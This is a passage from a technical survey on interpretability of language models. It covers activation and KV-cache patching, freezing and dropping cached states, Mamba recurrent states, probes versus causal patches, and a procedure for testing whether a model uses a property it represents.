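In the lowest layers, the label token does not yet contain information about the class, and by the highest layers the final position has already read it. The effects of the two middle bands add up to more than the full effect, so the bands probably partly duplicate each other.

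A label token's embedding contains nothing about the sentence before it, so attention has to bring the class there. In Qwen, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 do this, and none carries more than 5% of the effect. Gao and Gao also added the class by hand in a task based on word parity, which the model doesn't learn from examples. Adding it at both the label tokens and the final position raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, while adding it at only one had little effect, because a key is useful only if the final position has a query that matches it.

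Unlike patching hidden states, patching keys and values separately may combine a key from one run with a value from another to form a pair that no single hidden state would produce. This risk is smaller here because ordinary prompts can pair either class with either label. Many models also rotate keys, but not values, according to their position, so a key copied from elsewhere in a text keeps its old position. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) uses this difference to steer models by editing only the values. Gao and Gao's prompts match token for token, so the copied keys already have the correct position.

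Their evidence comes from short sentences, two classes and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The same division may not hold for other information in the cache. When Berg and Kaiser split their cache effect between keys and values, they found no consistent pattern across models.

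## Freezing or dropping earlier states to see how long they are needed

The patches described so far add information to a run. Removing information can show how long the model still needs an earlier position. For example, the model might stop processing "Colosseum" after layer 10 but keep reading its state until layer 20, and no longer need that position afterward because the final position now holds the content.

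### Freezing the upper layers

Freezing stops the processing at all earlier positions from some layer $k$ upwards, while the newest position runs through every layer as usual:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(k)} \quad \text{for } i < n \text{ and } \ell > k$$

The higher layers still multiply the frozen states by their own key and value matrices, so the newest position can attend to the earlier positions. The states at those positions are the same in every higher layer.

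Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, compared freezing with other ways of changing the earlier positions. Each one tests something different:

| Change from layer $k$ upwards | If the answer survives |
| --- | --- |
| freeze the earlier positions | they need no more processing |
| replace their states with noise of the same size | the newest position has nothing more to read there |
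| replace "Italy" with "France" | the newest position has already read the country |
| skip attention | the newest position needs no more attention, even to itself |

They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Yi, each with 32 layers, on naming capitals, answering questions about a paragraph and summarising news. A fourth model, Llemma, added and subtracted one-digit numbers. The table shows from which layer a change left performance at about its normal level:

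| Task | Freezing | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals | about 16 | about 20 to 25 |
| Arithmetic | 16 | about 29 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 20 (Llama 2), 25 (Yi), 30 (Mistral) | 25 to 27 (Llama 2), never (Yi, Mistral) |

For questions about capitals, the models no longer needed to process the question further from about layer 16, but they still needed to attend to it for several more layers. Replacing "Italy" with "France" had no effect in the top third of the layers, so the crossover layer was about two thirds of the way up.

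Skipping attention reduced arithmetic to chance at every layer tested. Ben Artzy and Schwartz suggest that arithmetic may need every token in every layer. But noise in the top tenth of the layers was harmless on the same task, so the model can't depend on the earlier tokens there. The drop in accuracy probably comes from removing attention at the newest position.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, but only at positions up to a random point in the text, and measured the change at later positions. Skipping a layer in the upper half hardly affected the later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet skipping those same layers at every position changed the predictions about as much as skipping lower ones. The upper half of the layers at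 a position therefore mostly serves the prediction made at that position. The experiment used only ten arithmetic problems, and skipping layers one at a time doesn't show that a model can do without all the upper ones at once, but the freezing results support the same conclusion.

Some methods use this to process prompts faster. *SwiftKV* (2024) computes the keys and values of all upper layers from the output of one middle layer, so prompt tokens skip most of the work above it. According to *RidgeFill* (2026), which compares such methods, SwiftKV recovers quality by retraining some matrices on about 680 million tokens, but still loses quality once it skips more than half the layers. A method called POP, which skips upper layers without retraining, has the same limit.

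### Locking one name

Freezing every earlier position at once can't show which of them still needed processing. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg freeze only the tokens of a name, an operation they call a lock. If $e$ stands for the positions of the name, a lock at layer $\ell$ sets

$$h_e^{(\ell+j)} \leftarrow h_e^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for all } j > 0$$

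They look for the earliest layer at which a lock leaves the model's original answer unchanged. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a lock at layer 9 preserves "German", but a lock at a much lower layer makes the model continue with a word like "The".

Over 2,000 facts per model, the earliest such layer was 4.61 on average in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For some facts it was as late as 15 or 20. Hochman and colleagues take this to mean that the fact is fully available in the name's state by then, but the lock shows only that the name's own positions need no more processing. All other positions still run through every layer, so the model could use "Angela Merkel" from the locked state to retrieve "German" at the final position. Ben Artzy and Schwartz stopped the processing of the other words too, which may be why they could freeze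 only from about layer 16.

Hochman and colleagues then searched for layers below the lock that the name can skip. They passed the name's state directly from one kept layer to the next. At the skipped layers, they gave the other positions the states of a different name, such as "Bill Gates", so that no information about Merkel was available there. Merkel's embedding could go straight to layer 4, and the output of layer 4 could go straight to layer 8, but passing the embedding straight to layer 5 made the model answer "English".

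A second search, allowed to end at any layer, usually found another path:

| Average over facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the first path, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

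For most facts, then, no single set of layers is necessary. In about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of one path to the end of the other. These interventions show what the layers can do, but they leave open whether the model uses the second path in ordinary runs. Where that path ends also depends on which state fills the skipped layers. When Hochman and colleagues used Merkel's latest state instead of Bill Gates's, the path ended 3.8 layers later in Llama and 2.8 layers later in Qwen, although its length hardly changed.

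Two further tests distinguish processing a name from other positions reading it. The first let the model finish processing the name, then replaced its state with another name's in all higher layers. The model lost the right answer in more than 99% of cases, so other positions still had to read the name after its processing was complete. The second test kept the finished state in the higher layers and put the other name's state in all lower ones. Llama kept the right answer in only 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44.0%. In the remaining cases, the models also needed something from the lower layers, where other positions read the name while it was still being processed.

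The states along the path also seldom identify the person explicitly, even though they can be enough to retrieve a fact about that person. When Hochman and colleagues inserted these states into the carrier prompt from *Patchscopes*, the model wrote out the full name for only 12.9% of Llama's paths and 9.1% of Qwen's.

### A cache that drops its oldest positions

If later positions absorb what the model needs from earlier ones, it might be possible to delete the earlier ones altogether. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*, rely on this idea. They argue that by the upper layers a token's state contains a compressed summary of distant text, so they freeze a growing share of the oldest tokens there. In a model with $N$ layers, the frozen share at layer $\ell$ of the upper half is

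$$1 - 0.5^{\,(\ell - N/2)/(N/2)}$$

With 32 layers, this freezes 29% of the tokens at layer 24 and half of them at the top.

DeLise and Cromelin tested directly whether such summaries exist. They gave five models a rolling cache, which holds the keys and values of 512 positions and discards the oldest whenever a new one arrives. A secret code appeared early in the text, followed by filler and then a question asking for the code. The model had to prefer the right code to three others, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

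The newest token can read 512 cached positions as well as its own. With the code 512 tokens back, the last token can still read it, and all five models scored 100%. With the code any further back, the answer has to come from another position that picked it up. The last two columns use a longer sentence to introduce the code:

| Model | Code 513 tokens back | 513 back, longer introduction | 521 back, longer introduction |
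| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

The results at 513 tokens are weaker evidence of memory than they look. The question takes about ten tokens, and all but the last could still attend to the code directly. The model could therefore retrieve the code at those earlier tokens in response to the question, and the last token only had to attend to them to get the result. At 521 tokens, nearly the whole question comes after the code has left the cache, so the model must have stored the code in the states of the filler words before the question began.

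DeLise and Cromelin also ran the models from scratch on only the last 512 tokens. This comparison is most useful when the code is still among those tokens but its introduction isn't. In that case, the models averaged 40.2%, against 95.8% with the rolling cache. Almost the same words were available in both runs, so the difference comes from the states. The model computed the cached state of the code while the text identifying it as the secret was still available.

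In a harder version, the text first announced that the secret code would follow a certain marker. The marker and the code came 32 to 1,024 filler tokens later, and by the end the code had been out of reach for up to about 250 tokens. When the gap after the announcement was shorter than the cache, Muse Glimmer found the code 95.4% of the time and Mistral 54.2%. When the gap was 512 tokens or more, the model also had to carry the announcement forward to recognise the code when it arrived. Muse Glimmer then scored 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three stayed close to chance.

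These experiments don't show which positions carry the code. An experimenter could look for them by patching groups of cached filler positions with keys and values from a run with a different code.

### Possible reach and retained content

The architecture limits how far back information can come from. Suppose a token can read $W$ positions in each layer, including its own. The oldest of them is $W-1$ steps back, and its state may already contain information from further back that it read in the layer below. If $R_\ell$ is the greatest distance from which information can have arrived after $\ell$ layers, then

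$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_{\ell+1} = R_\ell + (W-1), \qquad R_L = L(W-1)$$

In the rolling cache, $W$ is 513, so a model with 32 layers could in principle use a word from 32 × 512 = 16,384 tokens earlier.

This reach means only that a route exists. To cover the full distance, information would have to move by the maximum number of positions in every layer. At each stop, an attention head would have to pick it out from 512 other positions, and the state there would have to hold it alongside everything else. The equations don't guarantee that the weights will do this. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same reach because both have 32 layers, but when the code was 521 tokens back, Llama scored 56% and Mistral 89%. Mistral and Muse Glimmer have attention windows built into their design, so training may have taught them to pass information on, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

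### Deleting entries from the cache

Qasim and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which cache entries to delete. Two small Qwen2.5 models continued texts from a cache that held between 32 and 384 of 512 positions. Even with 384 positions, at most 28% of the 50 generated tokens matched those from the full cache. When the program recomputed the deleted keys and values from saved hidden states, all the generated tokens matched.

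Counting matching tokens exaggerates the loss, because one changed word can change every word after it. Perplexity avoids this problem because it measures how well a model predicts a fixed text (lower is better). SmolLM2-135M had a perplexity of 26.5 with the full cache, 38.2 with only the last 128 positions, 65.3 with 64 and 135.4 with 32. Compared with the full cache, keeping only 128 positions raises cross-entropy by ln(38.2/26.5) ≈ 0.37 nats per token, and keeping only 32 raises it by 1.6.

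Some of this loss may have nothing to do with missing information. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes the first few dozen tokens of a text as anchors. They contain nothing the model needs for its prediction, but their keys take up part of the attention. Attention weights must add up to 1, so if a head gives the first token a weight of $a_{i1}$ and we delete that token, every other weight grows:

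$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}$$

If the first token had an attention weight of 0.8, dropping it makes all the other weights five times as large. Replacing the earlier states with noise, as Ben Artzy and Schwartz did, could disturb the weights in a similar way.

*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) keeps prompt tokens out of the upper layers' cache entirely, which can make the start of an answer unstable. Keeping a single prompt token there makes it more stable. According to *RidgeFill*, that token is the first in the sequence, and it can't contain anything about the prompt because information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones. But anchors like this one don't explain all the damage from deletion. StreamingLLM, one of the five methods that Qasim and colleagues tested, always keeps the first tokens, and it too matched at most 28% of the words.

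It also matters whether a deletion is permanent. Gao and colleagues compared H2O, which permanently deletes the positions that have received little attention so far, with a method that keeps the whole cache but lets each head read only about 128 positions at a time. Their results for Llama 2 7B were:

| Method | School arithmetic | Questions about a text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 23.0% | 60.0% |
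| About 128 positions, chosen as needed | 18.1% | 60.6% |
| H2O | 9.9% | 49.5% |

The texts in the second task averaged about 2,000 tokens. The model could thus answer from a small part of the cache at each step, but the part it needed changed from word to word. The model may still need a position later even if it doesn't need it for the next word.

### Recurrent models

A transformer can return to an old position as long as the cache holds it. A recurrent model can't, because each layer compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size. In Mamba, the best-known recent design of this kind, a layer updates its recurrent state $r_t$ with the input $x_t$ at each token and computes its output $y_t$ from the result:

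$$r_t = A_t \odot r_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t r_t + D x_t$$

The entries of $A_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the old state remains. $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current input, so the layer can keep some tokens and let others fade. A short convolution in each layer also mixes in the inputs of the last few tokens.

The recurrent state moves from one token to the next within the same layer, so passing information on doesn't use up layers and the limit of $L(W-1)$ doesn't apply. The counterpart of a whole-sequence patch is also much smaller. If, after some token, we replace the recurrent states and the convolutions' recent inputs in every layer with those from the source run, the model must continue exactly as in that run when it reads the same next words, however long the earlier text was.

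In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) patched a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. A typical prompt introduces three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The answer is "Lucas". They changed one name and patched the input of one layer at one position, leaving the inputs of all other layers alone. Patching layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.

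To find out which layers move information between tokens, they first gave every layer's convolution its inputs from the prompt with the changed name, at all positions. They then restored one layer at a time until accuracy was back to about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was in only 18% of the sets, so it seems to mostly process each token separately.

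Patching the recurrent state in layer 39 shows how long Mamba holds a name. The patches had an effect from the token after the name to the final token. The effect starts one token late because the convolution moves each name one position to the right. In a transformer, patching the positions between a name and the end of the prompt often has no effect, because the final position can read directly from the name's position. In Mamba, the recurrent state has to carry the name through all of those positions. Yet the output of layer 39 mattered only at the final token. In a reduced version of the model that kept only the important connections, removing that layer's output connections at all other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

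A recurrent model's hidden state may contribute little to the next answer even if it nearly determines the current one. In *Refit the Probe*, Mamba-130M had to report, at each position of a sequence, whether the number of ones so far was odd (Parity) or how deeply the brackets were nested (Dyck-2). Patching a single position one block before the end recovered nearly all of the difference between the source and target runs, although the last block's recurrent state still came from the target's history. On Parity, the patched model gave the source's answer in 96.6% of cases, close to the 99.4% accuracy of unpatched runs.

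But such a patch leaves the recurrent states of all lower blocks unchanged. At the next position, those blocks continue from the target's history, and only the last block's recurrent state contains anything from the source. The model's next answer should therefore mostly follow the target again.

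## Telling what is used from what is only carried along

A language model's hidden states can contain information the model uses to predict the next word, information it uses to predict a later word, and information that affects no prediction and is there only because the network copied it. A probe can detect all three. A patch scored only on the next word can't distinguish information that matters later from information that never matters.

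### A word that matters one step later

Suppose every sentence in a small artificial language consists of a colour, the word "a", either "p" or "q", the word "b", and then the same "p" or "q" again, as in "red a p b p" and "green a q b q". The colour never helps predict a later word. The first "p" or "q" doesn't help predict the next word, which is always "b", but it determines the word after that.

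A transformer with two layers can leave "p" at its own position. When it reaches "b", an attention head in the second layer looks one position back and copies the word it finds there. A recurrent model can't look back, so it has to hold "p" in its state while it predicts and reads "b", as Mamba did with names. If the source run is "red a p b" and the target run is "green a q b", patches give these results:

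| What the patch replaces | Word after "a q" | Word after "a q b" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer: state at "q" after layer 1 | b | p |
| Transformer: state at "q" after layer 2 | b | q |
| Transformer: state at "green", any layer | b | q |
| Recurrent model: the whole state after "q" | b | p |

Nothing changes in the middle column. An experimenter who scored only the next word would conclude that "q" matters as little as "green". Scoring one more word reveals the difference, but only if the patch comes before the last layer, because the top row of the grid doesn't feed into any later position.

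### Enough for the next word, enough for the whole future

A summary $S_t$ of the first $t$ words is a sufficient statistic for the next word if the full text would not improve the prediction:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid S_t)$$

It is sufficient for the whole future if the same holds for all later words together:

$$p(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = p(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots \mid S_t)$$

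After "red a p", a summary that records only the position in the sentence is sufficient to predict the next word. To predict the rest of the sentence, it must also record "p", which takes one bit if "p" and "q" are equally common.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, investigated whether transformers keep the larger summary. They used sequences from hidden Markov models. An observer who knows the rules of such a process but can't see its current state can hold a belief $\eta$, a row of probabilities with one entry for each possible state. After token $x$, the observer updates it to

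$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief is sufficient for predicting all future tokens because the past affects them only through the current hidden state.

One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its three states are "about to emit the 0", "about to emit the 1" and "about to emit the random bit". The update rule gives:

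| Tokens so far | Belief over the three states | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that another 0 follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

A model that only had to predict the next token could treat these three beliefs as one. It would then lose information needed to predict the token after that, unless it could recover the information from the earlier text.

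To test for such distinctions, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit showing whether they differ. This process has 36 beliefs, many with the same next-token prediction. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's hidden states to the beliefs. Distances between the mapped states closely matched those between the true beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) and matched those between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). So the transformer had kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token.

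These distinctions could be read from all the layers together but not from any single layer, and the last layer represented them poorly. In a second process, where different beliefs lead to different next-token predictions, the belief could be read from the last layer. This fits the architecture, because the model uses the last layer's state only to predict the next token.

Shai and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a recurrent network must keep everything relevant to the whole future in its state to predict each next token as well as possible. They note that the implication for transformers is much less clear. A transformer can return to earlier positions and work out the belief again. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Their experiments only read the beliefs. Dai and colleagues supply some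 of the missing evidence that a model uses them, by patching Qwen3-1.7B at the final position.

### Do models encode only what the next word requires?

A stricter hypothesis is that a model encodes a feature only if predicting the next token requires it. One researcher tested this in 2026 by training transformers with at most 13 million parameters on seven kinds of data: Othello games, music by Bach, routes through cities, flight records, sequences of permutations, mazes and web server logs. The scores below are the differences in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks.

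The first results mostly agreed with the hypothesis. Probes could read the Othello board (+0.34), which determines the legal moves, and transplanting a state from another game shifted the predicted moves accordingly. The position of a note within the bar, which isn't needed to predict the next pitch, was absent (+0.006), and transplanting it changed predictions less than a random control did. The city data were less clear. Most of the transplant's effect was already present in the embeddings, so it was not evidence that the network had worked out a location from the route.

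The researcher then published two predictions before training the models concerned, and both failed:

| Feature | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting cell of a maze, late in the path | at most +0.10 | +0.152 |
| Number of large responses so far in a web session | at most +0.10 | +0.29, or +0.22 after controlling for position |

After the maze result, the researcher proposed a weaker claim, called "carry-through", that attention copies features of distinctive input positions forward whether or not the model needs them. Carry-through correctly predicted that the size of the first response in a web session would remain readable (+0.168). It can't explain the count, which the model has to add up over many tokens. The researcher gave carry-through about a 40% chance of passing the next serious test, and gave similar odds to the objection that it merely restates what attention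 does.

The evidence against the two failed predictions comes from probes, so it doesn't show whether the models used the starting cell or the count. A feature can also be helpful without being required. For example, a session that has had many large responses may be more likely to produce another, in which case the count would improve the next prediction.

### Preparation and by-products

Training on next-word prediction does reward information that is useful later. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the model's weights as used at position $i$. Up to a constant factor, the gradient that updates the weights is

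$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big( \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{j > i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \Big)$$

The first term improves the prediction made at position $i$. The second improves what later positions read from it.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways an earlier position could come to hold information that is useful later. In "pre-caching", the model computes something there that is irrelevant to the current prediction but useful for a later one. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the current prediction also help with a later one. In the artificial language, the model doesn't need to prepare "p" for later use, because the token's embedding already contains it. If the last word were a translation of "p", a model that translated "p" before reaching "b" would be pre-caching.

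Wu and colleagues separated the two by training without the second term of the gradient, which they call myopic training. They first built a task that rewards preparation. Each position receives a random number $x_n$, and the model must sometimes output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if the first layer computes the sine at each position and the second layer adds the sines. After ordinary training, probes found each number's sine at that number's position, although the prediction there never uses it. In one version of the task, the error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

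Natural text gave a much smaller difference. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Ordinary, but each position sees only its own token | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so a model can get about 94% of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later tokens. In Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. However, these models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the myopic versions began with whatever preparation the models had already learned.

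In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. The amount of preparation therefore doesn't depend on model size alone. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in the myopic and ordinary models, so simple syntax doesn't seem to require preparation.

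Rofin and colleagues also identify a third source of features that are useless where they appear. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps at some positions, the model may compute it at others too. They traced this in a model trained on Othello moves, where some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The training signal from the immediate prediction didn't clearly affect how well the model represented those squares, but the signals from later predictions and from shared weights both improved the representation. Shared weights could also explain the count in the web logs without any copying of inputs.

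For a finished model, they propose a measure that compares a feature's effects on the next token and on later ones. They remove the feature at position $i$ and record $d_j$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for token $j$ with and without it:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A high $Q$ means that the feature mainly affects later tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, features with an unusually high or low $Q$ were more often related to code and other formal text. Features with a high $Q$ also contributed less than other features to a linear map that predicts words several tokens ahead. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But a linear map finds only future words that are almost directly readable from the state, and prepared information may need more processing before it determines a word. The result shows that predicting future words from a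 state is a poor test of preparation.

Even if most stored information is a by-product, storing and predicting can compete for space in the same vector. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, separated the two by inserting an extra token after each word, where the model makes its prediction. They discarded that token's keys and values after 64 steps, so beyond that distance the model could attend only to the ordinary word positions. This lowered the loss at all five sizes they tested, from 3.107 to 3.065 in the smallest model (53 million parameters) and from 2.458 to 2.390 in the largest (1.7 billion). A control with the same extra computation, but with storage and prediction at the same position, reached a loss of 2.410 in the largest model. So about 0.05 of the 0.07 improvement came without separation, which added the other 0.02.

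Sometimes a model needs a later word to choose the next one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had Qwen3 models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found internal features for "accountant" before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning because the representation of the later word also shapes the words leading up to it. They don't count a model as planning just because a later word can be decoded, since a probe could also predict the future output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no plan.

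### Readable rhymes that the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied a probe and a patch at the same positions in models completing rhyming couplets, such as one beginning "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". The rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break predicted that word better than probes at the tokens after it.

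Patching the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme switched up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions to the new rhyme, with the strongest effect at layer 33. The same patch switched almost none in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. This second patch left the original rhyme readable at the line break, yet the completions used the new one. In these two models, the copy of the rhyme at the line break was therefore not enough to introduce or preserve a rhyme.

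These models were tested on only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, and the 63% figure has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. But the difference between the models is large, and the probes alone did not show it. In Gemma, patching five attention heads at the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, nearly as often as replacing the whole state. The patch changed only the part of those heads' outputs that came from the rhyme word.

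### Answers that ignore a readable property

The couplets don't have a right answer that the models failed to give. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied questions that do. Six base models and their post-trained versions, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI and whether an English statement was true. Laubrock measured both probes and answers with the sensitivity

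$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC})$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Guessing gives 0, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank the two classes the wrong way round.

For authorship, the probes had a median $d'$ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The $d'$ of the models' answers was mostly near or below zero. After post-training, Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper articles. However, the probes' success is weak evidence about the networks, because simple classifiers could detect authorship from word frequencies in the text as well as the probes did, or better.

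Negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are a stronger case, because word frequencies can't settle whether they are true. Probes at the last token of the prompt separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 4.54. Two base models nevertheless answered badly, and supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues largely or fully repaired them:

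| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

The truth of a statement was readable at the position that produces the answer, but the base models' answers hardly followed it or went against it. When a probe trained on statements without "not" was applied to negated statements in these models, it ranked false statements above true ones, as if it detected only whether the city and country belong together. This may explain the models' answers, but Laubrock didn't test whether they followed the probe's direction statement by statement.

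Changing the same state supports the distinction between information that can be read from it and information the model uses. Laubrock shifted the state at the last position along the direction that separates true from false negated statements. This moved the answer by 1.07 nats in the fine-tuned OLMo 2 but by only 0.09 in the base model, no more than shifts along control directions did.

### Exchanging states between checkpoints

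Laubrock ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompt and copied hidden states from one into the other to find where fine-tuning had changed the answers. Copying the Apertus base model's states into every position of one layer between 24 and 32 gave the fine-tuned model a $d'$ of 0.24 to 0.37 on the textbook summaries. The base model scored 0.43, which the patched model did not match because the two models have different weights.

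Fine-tuning had made authorship judgments on these summaries worse. Exchanging states at layer 16 of 32 gave:

| Target model | Unpatched | Source's states at the text | Source's states after the text | Source model's own score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | little change | −0.61 | −0.50 |
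| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.50 | little change | 0.04 | −0.12 |

The positions after the text hold the question and the cue for the answer. Swapping the states at these positions transferred the whole difference between the two versions, while swapping those at the text's positions transferred almost none of it. Some patched models went beyond the source model's score, most clearly in the first row, so combining two networks can produce effects that neither has alone.

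Fine-tuning may still have changed how the text is processed despite the null result for the text at layer 16, because information from the target's own text states had already reached later positions by then. Exchanging the text's states in lower layers, up to layer 12, transferred part of the difference in Apertus, but in OLMo 2 the exchange had no effect in any layer.

A sweep over layers was even more important for the negated statements. The table shows how much of the repair the fine-tuned OLMo 2's states brought to the base model:

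| Patched layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions of the statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| Positions after the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

From layer 20 on, patching the final position alone produced 89% of the repair, and the statement's states no longer contributed. Laubrock had first patched only layers 8 and 16, which missed the peak at the statement. In Apertus, patching the statement's states never transferred more than 23% of the repair, while patching the positions after it transferred 96% by layer 10. Fine-tuning can therefore repair the same kind of answer by changing how the model represents the statement or how later positions use it.

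Fine-tuning can also quickly change whether a model uses readable information. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts with correct authorship labels. Its $d'$ on unseen news texts rose to 4.28, compared with 0.13 after training with random labels. On the chat messages it fell to −0.58, probably because the features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it in chats.

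### Pairing each probe with a patch

These experiments suggest a procedure for testing whether a model uses a property, such as the landmark or the rhyme, at a given position and layer:

1. Choose prompt pairs that differ in the property and for which the property changes the next word or a known later word.
2. Train a probe on the hidden states at that position and layer. Compare it with the same probe on an untrained network, on shuffled labels and on the words alone.
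3. Patch the whole hidden state at the same position and layer, and score the next word.
4. Continue both the patched and the unpatched run with the same fixed text, and score the later words.
5. If the whole-state patch works, change only what the probe reads, and compare the effect with random changes of the same size.
6. If it fails, patch the position together with other positions that hold the property, and repeat the sweep in lower and higher layers.

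For the fifth step, suppose the probe computes a score $\hat r = w \cdot h + c$ from the hidden state $h$, and the source run's score is $r^*$. The smallest change that gives the target state this score is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (r^* - \hat r)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

Multiplying by $w$ and adding $c$ gives $\hat r + (r^* - \hat r) = r^*$, as required. Dai and colleagues use a version of this patch for probes with several outputs and restrict it to the directions in which the hidden states vary most. They also use two broader patches at the same position, one of the whole state and one of all those directions.

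Their results show why the narrow patch is useful. In Qwen3-1.7B, probes could read bigram statistics whether or not the emissions were noisy. These statistics predict the next symbol from the latest one alone. Changing them steered the prediction almost as well as changing the full belief when the latest symbol nearly identified the hidden state, but had essentially no effect when the emissions were noisy. The whole-state patch worked in both cases, so it could not have shown that the model didn't use the bigram statistics when the emissions were noisy.

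The combined results have different readings:

| Probe | Effect on the next word | Effect on later words | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| succeeds | yes | yes or no | the next word depends on the property here |
| succeeds | no | yes | the model keeps the property here for later |
| succeeds | no | no | the property is only carried along, or another copy decides |
| fails | yes | yes or no | the probe can't read the form in which the model holds it, or the patch moved something else |

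The third row is the hardest to interpret. Cheng and Zhang's task probes belong there, although patching many positions together sometimes transferred the task. If patching every position known to hold the property also fails, in all layers and in both directions, the model probably carries the property along without using it, at least for the prompts and later words tested.
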